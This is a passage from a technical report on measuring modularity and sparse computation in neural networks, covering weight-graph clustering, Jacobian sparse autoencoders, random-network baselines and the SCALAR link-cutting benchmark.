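
$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.1\\0.1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0.1&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

For $W_1$, we group each input with the output it drives strongly. The edges leaving each group have a total strength of 0.2, and each group has a volume of 2.2, so the n-cut is $2\times 0.2/2.2=0.18$. $W_2$ contains the same four weights in different places. Its best division puts the weak input in a group by itself, and the n-cut is $0.2/0.2+0.2/4.2=1.05$.

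Filan and colleagues use shuffled networks as their null baseline, and $W_2$ is such a shuffle of $W_1$. The comparison would be useless for four neurons, since two of the six ways to arrange these weights score 0.18. But a layer that connects 256 neurons to another 256 has 65,536 weights, and shuffling them will almost never group them well.

### Spectral clustering

A network with a thousand neurons has far too many possible divisions to try them all. Spectral clustering finds a good one approximately. Let $A$ be the matrix of edge strengths and $D$ the diagonal matrix of each neuron's total edge strength. The algorithm computes

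$$L_{\text{norm}}=D^{-1}(D-A)=I-D^{-1}A$$

and takes the $k$ eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. Each neuron has one entry in each eigenvector, and the algorithm uses these $k$ numbers as the neuron's coordinates. Neurons with strong links end up close together. A standard method called k-means then sorts the points into $k$ clusters.

For $W_1$ the eigenvalues are 0, 0.18, 1.82 and 2. The first eigenvector has the same entry for every neuron, so it can't be used to divide them into groups. The second is $(1,-1,1,-1)$, with the inputs listed before the outputs, and its signs group the first input with the first output and the second input with the second output. No division into two groups can have an n-cut below the second eigenvalue, so 0.18 is the lowest possible. For $W_2$ the second eigenvalue is 1, so no division could have an n-cut much below 1.05.

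Each row of $D^{-1}A$ is a list of probabilities that sum to 1, so $D^{-1}A$ is the kind of matrix Courtois studied. An eigenvalue of $L_{\text{norm}}$ near 0 corresponds to a factor near 1 in his theory. A network with four separate parts has four eigenvalues of exactly 0, and weak links between the parts raise three of them slightly. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) therefore counts modules by finding the largest gap between successive eigenvalues.

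Another option is to search for the division with the highest $Q$, as the popular Louvain algorithm does. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) explains that this works badly in layered networks because a module that runs through several layers has links only between neighbouring layers. This makes the module too sparsely connected to score well on $Q$, so the algorithm tends to split it.

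### Clusters in image classifiers

Filan and colleagues mostly studied small multi-layer perceptrons with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, which learned to classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. After training a network they pruned it, removing weights in stages while training continued, until 90 percent were zero. They used 12 clusters and 50 shuffled copies, and trained five networks in each condition. These are the averages for digits:

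| Training | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks that beat all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, unpruned | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout, unpruned | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Plain, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| $L_2$ penalty, pruned | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |
| $L_1$ penalty, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |

Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and the two penalties push weights towards zero. Before training, the n-cut was between 10.2 and 10.4.

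Pruning lowers the n-cut a lot, but it lowers it nearly as much in the shuffled copies, so most of the drop comes from weight sparsity. The trained networks still score below their shuffled copies, by about ten standard deviations of the shuffled scores with plain training and 23 with dropout. This gap is too large to be chance, but it is small in absolute terms. In a plain pruned network, 74 percent of the average cluster's connection strength leads out of the cluster, compared with 77 percent in a shuffled copy. With dropout, the figures are 70 and 77 percent. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the first version of the study, used four clusters and 320 shuffles, and it describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

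The $L_1$ result is odd because the shuffled copies look far more modular than the trained network. This may be because shuffling a few strong weights among many tiny ones leaves small groups of neurons almost disconnected. Such groups brought the n-cuts of a few networks with an $L_2$ penalty close to zero, and those networks were retrained. A low n-cut can therefore come from a few weakly connected neurons, even when the rest of the network is not divided into modules.

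The result also depends on the type of network. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* includes perceptrons trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Of the ten trained without dropout, only one was more clusterable than all its shuffles, and five were less clusterable than all of theirs. Nine of the ten trained with dropout were more clusterable than all their shuffles. For convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, Filan and colleagues used the filter channels as nodes. None of their 40 small pruned convolutional networks was more clusterable than all 50 of its shuffles. A larger one trained on CIFAR-10 with dropout and pruning was more clusterable than all its shuffles in all five runs, by a wide margin (6.34 against 7.98 for the shuffles).

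They also tested six well-known classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut, 2.91, but its shuffled copies averaged 2.94, so nearly all of its apparent modularity comes from its architecture, which engineers built with parallel branches.

Filan and colleagues suspected that learning produces clusters because different parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they put two digits side by side in one image. In one version, the network had to add the digits and give the last digit of the sum, so it was useful to process each half separately. In the other, both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it. After pruning, the gap between trained and shuffled n-cuts was 0.72 for the sums and 0.11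 for the repeated digits. But with clothing in place of digits, the gaps were 0.41 and 0.35, which is much weaker support.

Another experiment counts against reading the clusters as sub-tasks. It used networks trained on 3,000 images of pure noise with random labels. The ten networks without dropout memorised all the labels, and all were more clustered than their shuffled versions, by a gap of 0.41. That gap is larger than the one for plain training on real digits, even though random labels have no obvious sub-tasks. The gap vanished with 60,000 noise images, which were too many to memorise. Clusters in the weights therefore seem to form whenever a network learns, whether or not the task has parts.

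### Whether the clusters do different jobs

To find out what the clusters do, Hod, Filan and colleagues (*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, 2021) divided each image classifier's neurons into 16 or 32 clusters and split each cluster by layer. They compared each of these groups with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They repeated the analysis on a different graph, in which the weight of the edge between two neurons is the squared rank correlation of their activations over many images.

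The researchers measured the importance and coherence of each group of neurons. A group is important if removing it from the network greatly reduces accuracy, and coherent if its neurons respond to the same thing. One test of coherence checks whether removing the group hurts accuracy on some classes of image much more than others. Another constructs an image that excites the whole group as strongly as possible and records the strength of the response. This second test assumes that a single image can excite all the neurons only if they detect related features.

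If $p_i$ is the rank of group $i$ among its random rivals, as a fraction with low values for the most important or coherent groups, then

$$F=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i$$

summarises $n$ groups. $F$ would be 0.98 if the clusters were no different from random groups, and it is higher when unusually many groups rank near the top. For importance, clusters from the weights of the whole network scored 2.13 in a small perceptron and 2.54 in VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier.

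A few extreme groups can produce a high $F$, so Hod and colleagues also compared the average group with random ones. In VGG-16, removing a cluster did roughly 50 percent more damage on average than removing a random group. In a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, it did only about half as much damage as removing a random group, although $F$ was 1.50. Clustering by weights therefore finds some unusually important groups, but a typical cluster may not be one of them.

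The clusters were rarely specific to a class. In VGG-16, $F$ for class-specific damage was 0.49, well below the value for random groups. This isn't very surprising, since a useful part of an image classifier might well detect edges or fur, which many classes share. The artificial images gave better results, with an $F$ of 1.72 for the same clusters, though the clusters' responses were only about 9 percent stronger than those of random groups.

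Hod and colleagues found no clear overall difference between clusters from weights and clusters from correlations. But in the CIFAR-10 network, artificial images excited the correlation clusters about twice as strongly as random groups of neurons, and the weight clusters less strongly than random groups. The test probably favours correlations, because neurons that tend to be active together are easy to excite together. A cluster may also simply contain several copies of the same detector. Hod and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 network without dropout or an $L_2$ penalty, which should reduce such copying, and most of the effects remained.

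The clearest result comes from the networks that added two digits. Almost every cluster in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image, which was much less true of the random groups. Here clustering the weights did reveal a division of labour, though the researchers had designed the task to have one.

### From perceptrons to language models

In 2022 a participant in the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program looked for modules in two of Meta's OPT language models, with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* describes the search, which didn't use weight graphs because attention doesn't fit them well. Attention links token positions, so the size of the graph depends on the length of the text.

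The author first looked for a narrow interface, a point where one module passes only a small summary of its results to the next. The Jacobian across such an interface should have few nonzero singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its input along different directions). The attention layers of the small model showed no clear narrowing. An MLP layer did, with about 1,240 nonzero values out of a possible 1,536 for a two-token input. But OPT's neurons output zero when they are off, so this may reflect only activation sparsity. Testing much longer inputs was impossible because the Jacobian for a text of 768 tokens would take up about 1.4 terabytes.

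The second method compared activations on ten texts: four news articles, three machine learning papers and three pieces of code. In the later layers, texts of the same kind often produced vectors pointing in similar directions, most clearly for the papers and for the code from the Linux operating system. The vectors for the news articles hardly resembled one another. The author concluded that there was no strong evidence for or against modules. That seems right, since two papers could produce similar vectors even in a network without modules.

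According to the author, the field lacked an agreed definition of modularity, and the study needed more varied texts, a better measure of similarity, and directions other than the model's own coordinates. The author described success as removing everything from OPT except the part that writes code and having the model then answer a passage of Shakespeare with code.

Four years later, Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, found a way to build a graph from a transformer's weights alone. Instead of following the text from token to token, he measures how well the directions that one component writes to the residual stream match the directions that a later one reads. If $W$ is the writer's matrix and $R$ the reader's, the coupling coefficient is

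$$C=\frac{\lVert RW\rVert}{\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert W\rVert},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The product $RW$ is the virtual weight matrix of Elhage and colleagues, and rotating the stream doesn't change it. If the two components had random orientations, the average of $C^2$ would be exactly $1/d$ in a stream with $d$ dimensions. For GPT-2 small, where $d=768$, that corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.036.

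An attention head compares a query from one token with keys from others to determine which values to move, and an earlier head can affect the queries, keys or values. For the keys, 55 percent of the head pairs in GPT-2 small were coupled more strongly than chance by at least two standard deviations, and 34 percent were coupled more weakly by at least as much. In untrained models, only 2 to 3 percent of pairs were that far from chance in either direction. Training therefore makes some pairs of heads interact more and others less, as a nearly decomposable network would require, although these figures don't show that the pairs form groups.

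Wang kept the 1,051 strongest of 28,512 possible links between heads, comparing each link with others of the same kind and distance. The Louvain algorithm then grouped the linked heads into five communities, each spanning at least eight of the model's twelve layers. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the induction heads that earlier methods had identified. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

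Wang then gave the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens again, and measured how much better it predicted the repeat. Freezing the outputs of all 30 heads in the community at their averages removed 94.7 percent of this improvement, while freezing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9 percent. Freezing only the five induction heads removed 60.8 percent, so copying also depends on other heads in the community. The result held in six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, although in the larger ones the community could include more than half the heads in a layer.

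This is the best evidence so far that clusters in a transformer's weights reflect function. But the comparison with random sets overstates the method's success, since ablating any set that includes the five induction heads would cause most of the damage. A stricter control would keep those five in the set and choose the other 25 at random. Wang also ablated only this community, because its function was known in advance, so we don't know whether the other four have functions of their own.

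Some recent work clusters activations instead of weights, and the choice of baseline matters even more there. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) grouped the coordinates of the residual stream by how their values correlate across 1,000 texts, then measured how much of each layer's Jacobian the groups accounted for. In the untrained language model OLMo 3 7B, the groups accounted for more than random groups of the same sizes at all 32 layers, the largest effect in any model they tested. Someone who looked only at the trained model could easily have credited training with structure that comes from the architecture.

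### What the weights leave out

Clustering the weights ignores the inputs the network receives, and therefore how often each neuron is active. A weight of 1 from a neuron that is active on one input in a thousand counts ten times as much as a weight of 0.1 from a neuron that is always active, even though it passes on a hundredth as much on average. Using absolute values also hides cancellation. If one neuron affects another along two routes of equal strength and opposite sign, the graph shows two strong links, but their net effect may be zero.

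The sizes of the weights are also partly arbitrary. Suppose two inputs feed two hidden neurons, which feed two outputs, with the matrix $W_1$ at both steps. The best n-cut is 0.18, as before. If the first hidden neuron outputs its total input when that is positive and zero otherwise, as many do, then multiplying the weights into it by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 doesn't change the network's function. But this raises the best n-cut to 0.28 and moves the first output to the other group.

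Shuffling doesn't solve this, because it scatters the rescaled neuron's large weights over the whole layer. The shuffled copy differs from the original in the strength of its neurons as well as their grouping. Filan and colleagues fixed the scale of each neuron when they trained networks to be clusterable. Wang's coefficient avoids the problem by dividing by the size of both matrices, but it then can't distinguish a strong component from a weak one that uses the same directions.

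The residual stream is hard to represent in a graph of the original kind. If its coordinates are nodes, they connect everything to everything, and merely rotating them would change all the edges. Linking the components that write to the stream directly to those that read from it avoids the shared nodes, but almost every pair then has a nonzero link, and the analyst has to decide which links to keep. Among the roughly 620 million pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small, Wang found 140,927 with a coupling of at least 0.2, compared with 14 expected by chance. These are only about one pair in 4,400, and most of the other pairs are no more closely aligned than random directions.

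Superposition is harder to deal with, since a graph of neurons can miss modules made of features. The map with rows $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$ from the start of the report has an n-cut of 0.5 when the nodes are its neurons, but 0 when the nodes are the two directions it keeps separate. Wang points out that the latents of a sparse autoencoder also read from the stream and write to it through linear maps, so they could serve as nodes in the same kind of graph, but leaves that to future work.

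## Sparsity of the Jacobian between features

A large weight between two neurons means that one could affect the other, but not how much it does on a particular input. The Jacobian measures that effect. It also works for any choice of parts, so we can calculate it between the latents of sparse autoencoders instead of between neurons, and count how many earlier latents each latent depends on. This count tests whether the computation is sparse, but testing whether it is modular also requires checking whether the dependencies form groups.

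### What an entry of the Jacobian means

Suppose a layer turns inputs $x$ into outputs $y$. The entry of its Jacobian in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$J_{ij}(x)=\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}.$$

If $x_j$ rises by a small amount $\delta$ and the other inputs stay fixed, $y_i$ changes by about $J_{ij}\,\delta$. So if $J_{ij}$ is near zero at this input, a small change in $x_j$ alone hardly affects $y_i$ there.

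The output $y_i$ can depend on $x_j$ even if the Jacobian entry $\partial y_i/\partial x_j$ is zero at a particular input. Take $y=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-3)$ at the input $(1,1)$. Both entries are zero because the sum is below 3 and small changes keep it there, but raising $x_1$ to 4 raises $y$ to 2. For $y=x_1x_2$ at $(0,0)$, both entries are also zero. Even a large change in one input has no effect there, but raising both inputs to 1 raises $y$ to 1. The entry for $x_1$ changes with $x_2$, and at $(0,5)$ it is 5. We can conclude that an output doesn't depend on an input at all only if the entry is zero at every possible input.

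### One basis for many inputs

The number of near-zero entries also depends on the basis. Suppose a layer passes on its first input and discards its second, so that only one of the four entries of its Jacobian is nonzero. If we rotate the axes for both inputs and outputs by 45 degrees, all four become nonzero:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

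A change of basis can make a sparse Jacobian dense without changing what the layer does, and it can also make any Jacobian sparse. The singular value decomposition writes a Jacobian as $J=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ are rotations (possibly with a reflection) and $\Sigma$ is diagonal. If we describe the inputs in the directions given by $V$ and the outputs in those given by $U$, the Jacobian becomes $\Sigma$. A $1{,}000\times1{,}000$ matrix of random numbers has a million nonzero entries, but at most 1,000 when written in terms of its singular vectors. We can therefore make any layer look sparse on any one input, so sparsity obtained this way is not evidence that the layer's computation is sparse.

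The test becomes informative when it requires the same basis for many inputs. Suppose the layer's Jacobian is the diagonal matrix above on one input and the matrix of 0.5s on another. Each is diagonal in some basis, but no single choice of perpendicular axes for the inputs and outputs makes both diagonal, because the first matrix keeps only the direction $(1,0)$, the second keeps only $(1,1)$, and these directions are neither the same nor perpendicular. If one basis made the Jacobian sparse on millions of inputs, that sparsity would be a property of the layer.

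A sparse autoencoder comes close to providing such a basis, since its latents have the same directions on every input. But it has many more latents than dimensions. With 65,536 latents for a 1,024-dimensional vector, and 32 of them active at a time, different inputs can use different sets of directions. This allows more freedom than a single basis, but less than a new basis for every input. So we need to know how sparse the Jacobian would look in a network that had learned nothing.

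### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train two SAEs together, one on the vectors that enter an MLP and one on the vectors that leave it. Each SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents for a token and sets the rest to zero, with $k=32$ in the main experiments. The function from input latents $s_x$ to output latents $s_y$ is then

$$s_y=f_s(s_x)=e_y\big(f(d_x(\tau_k(s_x)))\big).$$

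The innermost function, $\tau_k$, keeps the $k$ largest latents. The decoder $d_x$ then turns them back into an input vector, the MLP $f$ computes an output from it, and the encoder $e_y$ turns that output into latents. Although $s_x$ already has at most 32 nonzero entries, applying $\tau_k$ makes the derivative with respect to every inactive latent exactly zero, which saves much computation.

Training minimises

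$$\mathcal{L}=\text{MSE}(x,\hat x)+\text{MSE}(y,\hat y)+\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|,$$

where MSE is the mean squared error of each reconstruction and $J$ is the Jacobian of $f_s$. The last term is an L1 penalty, meaning that it adds up absolute values. A penalty on squares would press mainly on the large entries, whereas this one presses equally on all of them, so it can drive the small entries towards zero and leave a few large ones in place. At most $k^2=1{,}024$ entries can be nonzero, so after the division the penalty is $\lambda$ times their average size. With $\lambda=0$ the method reduces to training two ordinary SAEs.

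For 1,000 tokens and 32,000 latents on each side, the full Jacobians would have about a trillion entries. Only the $32\times32$ block of active latents matters for each token, which cuts this to about a million. Farnik and colleagues also derive a formula for the block, so they don't have to run backpropagation once for each output latent:

$$J^{\text{active}}=\big(W_y^{\text{enc}}W_2\big)\,\text{diag}\big(\phi'(z)\big)\,\big(W_1W_x^{\text{dec}}\big).$$

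The right-hand bracket describes how strongly each active input latent drives each neuron. The middle factor contains the slopes of the neurons' nonlinear function at their current inputs $z$, and the left-hand bracket describes how strongly each neuron drives each active output latent. Training a pair on the smallest model took 72 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary SAE.

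The formula also accounts for cancellation, which a graph of absolute weights misses. Suppose an input latent connects to two neurons with a weight of 0.5 each, and the neurons connect to an output latent with weights of $0.4$ and $-0.4$. When both neurons are on, with slopes of 1, the Jacobian entry is $0.2-0.2=0$. When the second is off, the entry is 0.2.

### Results on the Pythia models

Farnik and colleagues tested the method on the 70, 160 and 410 million parameter versions of Pythia, a family of small open language models. Nothing forces the entries inside the active block to be exactly zero, so they counted how many exceeded thresholds such as 0.01, averaging over 10 million tokens. The Jacobian had far fewer large entries with Jacobian SAEs than with ordinary SAEs.

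Their appendix illustrates how unequal the links are. In layer 15 of the 410-million-parameter model, the entries for pairs of latents that are ever active together average about 0.0019 in absolute value, and half are below 0.0007. One of the strongest pairs has an entry of 0.40, about 200 times the average. Both of its latents respond to the first part of negative contractions, such as "didn" before "'t". In one example sentence, the input latent peaks at 19.4 and the output latent at 6.2. If the peaks fall on the same word, the input latent alone contributes roughly $0.40\times19.4\approx7.7$, more than enough to explain the output. We would expect this from sparse computation, although Farnik and colleagues picked the pair from the 32 strongest.

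The same statistics bear on whether one basis works for many inputs. When a pair of latents is active on several tokens, the size of their Jacobian entry typically varies by about a third of its average. The links between latents therefore seem fairly stable from one text to another. This estimate is rough because half the pairs occurred on six tokens or fewer.

Making the Jacobians sparser worsens reconstruction, but only slightly when the penalty is moderate. Farnik and colleagues judge the best compromise to be about $\lambda=0.5$ for the largest model and $\lambda=1$ for the smallest. At these values, the model predicts text only slightly worse from the reconstructed activations than it does with ordinary SAEs. Above $\lambda=1$, all the measures of quality get worse. Almost all of the degradation occurs in the output SAE, and Farnik and colleagues don't explain why.

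They then repeated the experiment on re-initialised models. The trained models had substantially sparser Jacobians, and the penalty also increased sparsity by a larger factor in them. With ordinary SAEs, which are trained without the penalty, the trained models' Jacobians were only modestly sparser than those of the re-initialised models. So a researcher who trains ordinary SAEs on either side of an MLP shouldn't expect very sparse links between them, because most of the sparsity appears only when the SAEs are trained with the penalty.

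### Scores that cannot tell trained from random

The comparison with random weights matters because other common measures of SAE quality often fail to distinguish trained models from models with random weights. One of these measures is automatic interpretability. A language model reads texts on which a latent is active and describes what they have in common. A model then uses this description to predict where the latent will be active in other texts, and the score is the accuracy of these predictions.

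Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes and on copies whose weights they had randomised in several ways. In many settings, the interpretability scores and reconstruction measures were similar for both. This is plausible because even a random network's activations preserve some of the regularities of the text it is given. A high score therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the network learned.

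*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomises parts of the autoencoder instead of the network, fixing either the latents' directions or their activation patterns at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on predicting properties of the text from a few latents with simple classifiers, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's behaviour through the latents.

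Farnik and colleagues report that the latents of Jacobian SAEs are about as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs. This is only weak reassurance, because interpretability scores don't reliably distinguish trained networks from random ones. The sparsity of the Jacobian did distinguish them, so it seems to pick up something that the scores miss. A more serious concern is that the latents may not be the network's own features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the known features in synthetic data. If the latents around an MLP are similarly far from the features it uses, sparse links between latents don't show that the links between features are sparse.

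### From a sparse Jacobian to a sparse computation

A sparse computation has a sparse Jacobian, but a computation that isn't sparse can have one too, as the examples of $\max(0,x_1+x_2-3)$ and $x_1x_2$ showed. Farnik and colleagues therefore checked whether the derivatives predict the effects of larger changes. They took 10 million pairs of active latents, lowered the input latent by 1 (its median value is 2.5), and measured the change in the output latent. In 97.7 percent of the pairs, the change was almost exactly the size of the Jacobian entry.

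"Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders" also traces how each output latent responds as one input latent varies over its usual range. Of 10,000 curves, 88 percent were straight lines, 10 percent were flat at zero up to some point, then jumped and continued as a straight line, and 2 percent had another shape. Jacobian SAEs produced noticeably more straight lines than ordinary SAEs, so the Jacobian penalty makes the derivative more reliable as well as sparser.

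This is good evidence, but the 97.7 percent figure is less impressive than it looks, because it includes many easy cases. Most pairs of latents have very little effect on each other, so a derivative near zero correctly predicts a change near zero. The failures are mostly of the most harmful kind, where the derivative is near zero but the change is large. In the 70-million-parameter model, 2.1 percent of the pairs failed this way, or about 22 of the 1,024 pairs for a single token. Farnik and colleagues traced these failures to the jumps: the latent sits just above the point where the output switches on, and lowering it by 1 switches the output off. A Jacobian that counts as sparse because only a few dozen of its entries are large could therefore be missing a similar number of real dependencies.

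The check also changes one latent at a time, so it can't detect pairs of latents that matter only in combination. It covers only active latents. An inactive latent might change the output a lot if it were switched on, but $\tau_k$ sets its derivative to zero. Those zeros come from activation sparsity, and Farnik and colleagues rightly exclude them from their percentages.

#### Scale and threshold

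Counting the entries above a fixed threshold can make a Jacobian look sparse when its entries are merely small. Suppose the entries are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. About 62 percent of them exceed 0.01 in absolute value. If we divide every entry by ten, fewer than one in a million do, although the pattern of dependence between features is the same. An L1 penalty pushes entries toward zero, so it could easily lower the count in this way without making the Jacobian sparser.

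Farnik and colleagues anticipate the objection and answer it with the norms

$$L_p=\Big(\sum_{ij}|J_{ij}|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The larger $p$ is, the more the norm depends on the largest entries. For example, four entries of 1 have an $L_1$ norm of 4 and an $L_\infty$ norm (the limit for very large $p$) of 1. Halving all four entries halves both norms, but setting three to zero lowers $L_1$ to 1 and leaves $L_\infty$ at 1. In one layer of the smallest model, the penalty lowered $L_1$ and $L_2$ much more than it lowered the norms with large $p$, so the Jacobians shrank a little, but most of the effect was sparsity.

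This answers the objection for the comparison between Jacobian SAEs and ordinary ones. The comparison between trained and random networks needs the same check, because it also counts entries above thresholds. If training only made an MLP's outputs smaller, the trained network would still pass the published test.

Even a measure that ignores the overall scale would depend on the scale of each latent. If an MLP's output vectors are ten times as long in one direction as in another, latents that point in the long direction will tend to have larger Jacobian entries, however many inputs they depend on. One remedy would be to multiply each entry by the typical activation of its input latent and divide it by that of its output latent. An entry of 0.5 would then mean that the input typically accounts for about half the output.

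#### Found or created

Another objection is that the method makes only the autoencoders sparse, not the language model. It is true that the model's weights don't change, and a researcher who wants a model with few connections could prune it or train it with sparse weights from the start. But the MLP is part of $f_s$, and the SAEs only determine the features used to describe it. If every output direction of an MLP depended on every input direction, no accurate description could make the links between features few and stable across inputs.

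The weak point in this reply is the word "accurate", because the SAEs don't reconstruct the activations perfectly and the penalty encourages them to leave out whatever is hard to connect sparsely. The damage is mainly to the output SAE, which fits this suspicion, since dropping output latents that depend on many inputs is one way to reduce the penalty. The random networks are the best control available, because SAEs trained on them have the same freedom but produce less sparse Jacobians. The extra sparsity in trained networks must therefore come from the networks, provided that the difference remains after correcting for scale.

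This result covers only single MLP layers in small models. As with sparse weights, a few dependencies per layer can still multiply into many over several layers. Between one MLP's output latents and the next MLP's input latents, the model also adds the output to the residual stream, rescales the stream and mixes information across tokens. We can't infer from sparse links inside the MLPs how many links these steps create.

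Sparse Jacobians on individual tokens also don't show whether the network has modules. Each token activates its own set of 32 input latents and 32 output latents, so an output latent could depend on three input latents on every token and still depend on hundreds of different ones over a long text. To look for modules, we would have to combine the Jacobians from many tokens into one graph and cluster it, taking the same precautions about baselines as for weights.

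### Cutting the links

A more direct test of whether small links matter is to cut them. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, built a benchmark on this idea. They begin by scoring every link between an upstream latent $j$ and a downstream latent $i$ with integrated gradients:

$$a_{ij}=s_j\int_0^1 J_{ij}(t\,s)\,dt.$$

Here $s$ is the vector of upstream latents on one input. The formula averages the derivative along a straight path from zero to $s$ and multiplies it by the latent's actual value $s_j$. Averaging captures effects that a derivative at the end of the path would miss, for example when an output switches on halfway. Multiplying by $s_j$ removes most of the dependence on the units of the upstream latents. Fillingham and colleagues approximate the integral with five points and combine the scores from 576 positions in the training text.

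They then keep only the $n$ strongest links, so that each downstream latent receives input only from the upstream latents still linked to it. For each $n$, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the cut model's predicted probabilities are from the original model's. The SCALAR score is the area under the curve of divergence against $n$. A low score means that a few links are enough to approximate the original model's predictions.

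Fillingham and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs, Jacobian SAEs and their new design, the Staircase SAE. Most of their experiments use a tiny four-layer transformer with 216,000 parameters that predicts Shakespeare one character at a time. Each ordinary SAE has 512 latents, so there are $512\times512=262{,}144$ possible links.

#### Jacobian SAEs on the benchmark

Jacobian SAEs did worse on this benchmark than their loss function would suggest. They lowered the MLP score by 24.5 percent in the second layer and 9.6 percent in the third, but raised it by 14 percent in the fourth. In the first layer they made the score about seven times as high, though it was still small compared with the other layers' scores. These results use the $\lambda$ for each layer that gave the lowest score on the benchmark itself, which should have favored the method. Fillingham and colleagues report a total improvement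 of 8.54 percent, but the layer scores in their appendix add up to an improvement of only about 1 percent, well within the margin of error.

A variation of the benchmark helps explain the disappointing result. The main score counts both the SAE pair's reconstruction errors and the damage done by cutting links. Comparing the cut model with an uncut model that already contains the SAEs isolates the effect of cutting the links. By this measure, the strongest penalty reduced the third layer's score by a factor of about 11, but it raised that layer's main score from 157,000 to 403,000. The penalty did concentrate the computation in a few links, but the SAE pair no longer described the model well. In the fourth layer, the penalty made even the isolated score worse.

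Farnik and colleagues found a range of $\lambda$ with little loss of reconstruction on the Pythia models. The trade-off may therefore be milder in larger networks, or when the SAEs have more latents per dimension. The toy model had eight latents per dimension, and the Pythia experiments had 32 or 64.

#### Staircase SAEs

When researchers train SAEs separately at different depths, one SAE may use several latents for a feature that another represents with one. A feature that simply passes along the residual stream then produces several links, none of which corresponds to any computation by the model. Staircase SAEs avoid this by having the SAE at each depth reuse all the latents from earlier depths and add new ones, so a feature can keep the same latent across depths.

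Fillingham and colleagues report that Staircase SAEs improve the relative score by 63 percent across whole transformer blocks. The relative score is the area divided by the number of possible links, and nearly all the improvement comes from this division. At the last block, a Staircase pair has twenty times as many possible links as an ordinary pair. Its area was 2.26 times as large, which is worse, but dividing by twenty times as many links turned this into an 89 percent improvement. Over all four blocks, the area got worse by 29 percent.

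The paper warns that adding inactive latents can improve the relative score, and that the undivided score can favour a small, densely connected set of latents. But someone who wants to read the circuit cares about the number of links, not the fraction of possible links that exist. The results are better across an MLP with its residual connection, where the undivided score improves by 19 percent, but all of that improvement comes from the first block.

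In GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), the relative score improved by 38.7 percent over the three layers tested. Sharing latents didn't seem to make them harder to understand. In a blind comparison of 1,000 latents of each type, human judges preferred the ordinary one 348 times and the Staircase one 342 times, and had no preference in the rest.

SCALAR compares ways of describing one trained model. It can show which SAEs need fewer links, but to learn whether training made the model's computation sparse, we would also need scores for a random model.

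### Gated layers and attention

The MLPs in Pythia and GPT-2 are of an older type. Most recent language models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two quantities:

$$y=W_2\big(\phi(W_1x)\odot Vx\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Farnik and colleagues expect their method to extend to these fairly easily, and the formula for the Jacobian does need only one more term:

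$$J^{\text{active}}=W_y^{\text{enc}}W_2\big[\text{diag}\big(\phi'(z)\odot u\big)W_1+\text{diag}\big(\phi(z)\big)V\big]W_x^{\text{dec}},\qquad z=W_1\hat x,\quad u=V\hat x.$$

The linearity check is harder to apply to gated MLPs. One input latent can affect both factors of the product, so the response may be nonlinear even where $\phi$ is linear. When two latents act on different factors, the effect of each can depend entirely on the value of the other. The figure of 97.7 percent comes from MLPs without this multiplication, so we can't use it to judge how far to trust the Jacobian in a gated one.

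Fillingham and colleagues trained Jacobian SAEs only across MLPs, whereas ordinary and Staircase SAEs can be placed anywhere in the residual stream. They left out attention because the full Jacobian of an attention layer has an entry for every pair of coordinates at every pair of positions. For GPT-2 small and a text of 1,024 tokens, they estimate that it would require 2.25 terabytes of memory. Even the rescaling step before each MLP was too computationally demanding to include in training, because every output of that step depends on every input. In their toy model, they replaced it with a function that acts on each coordinate separately.

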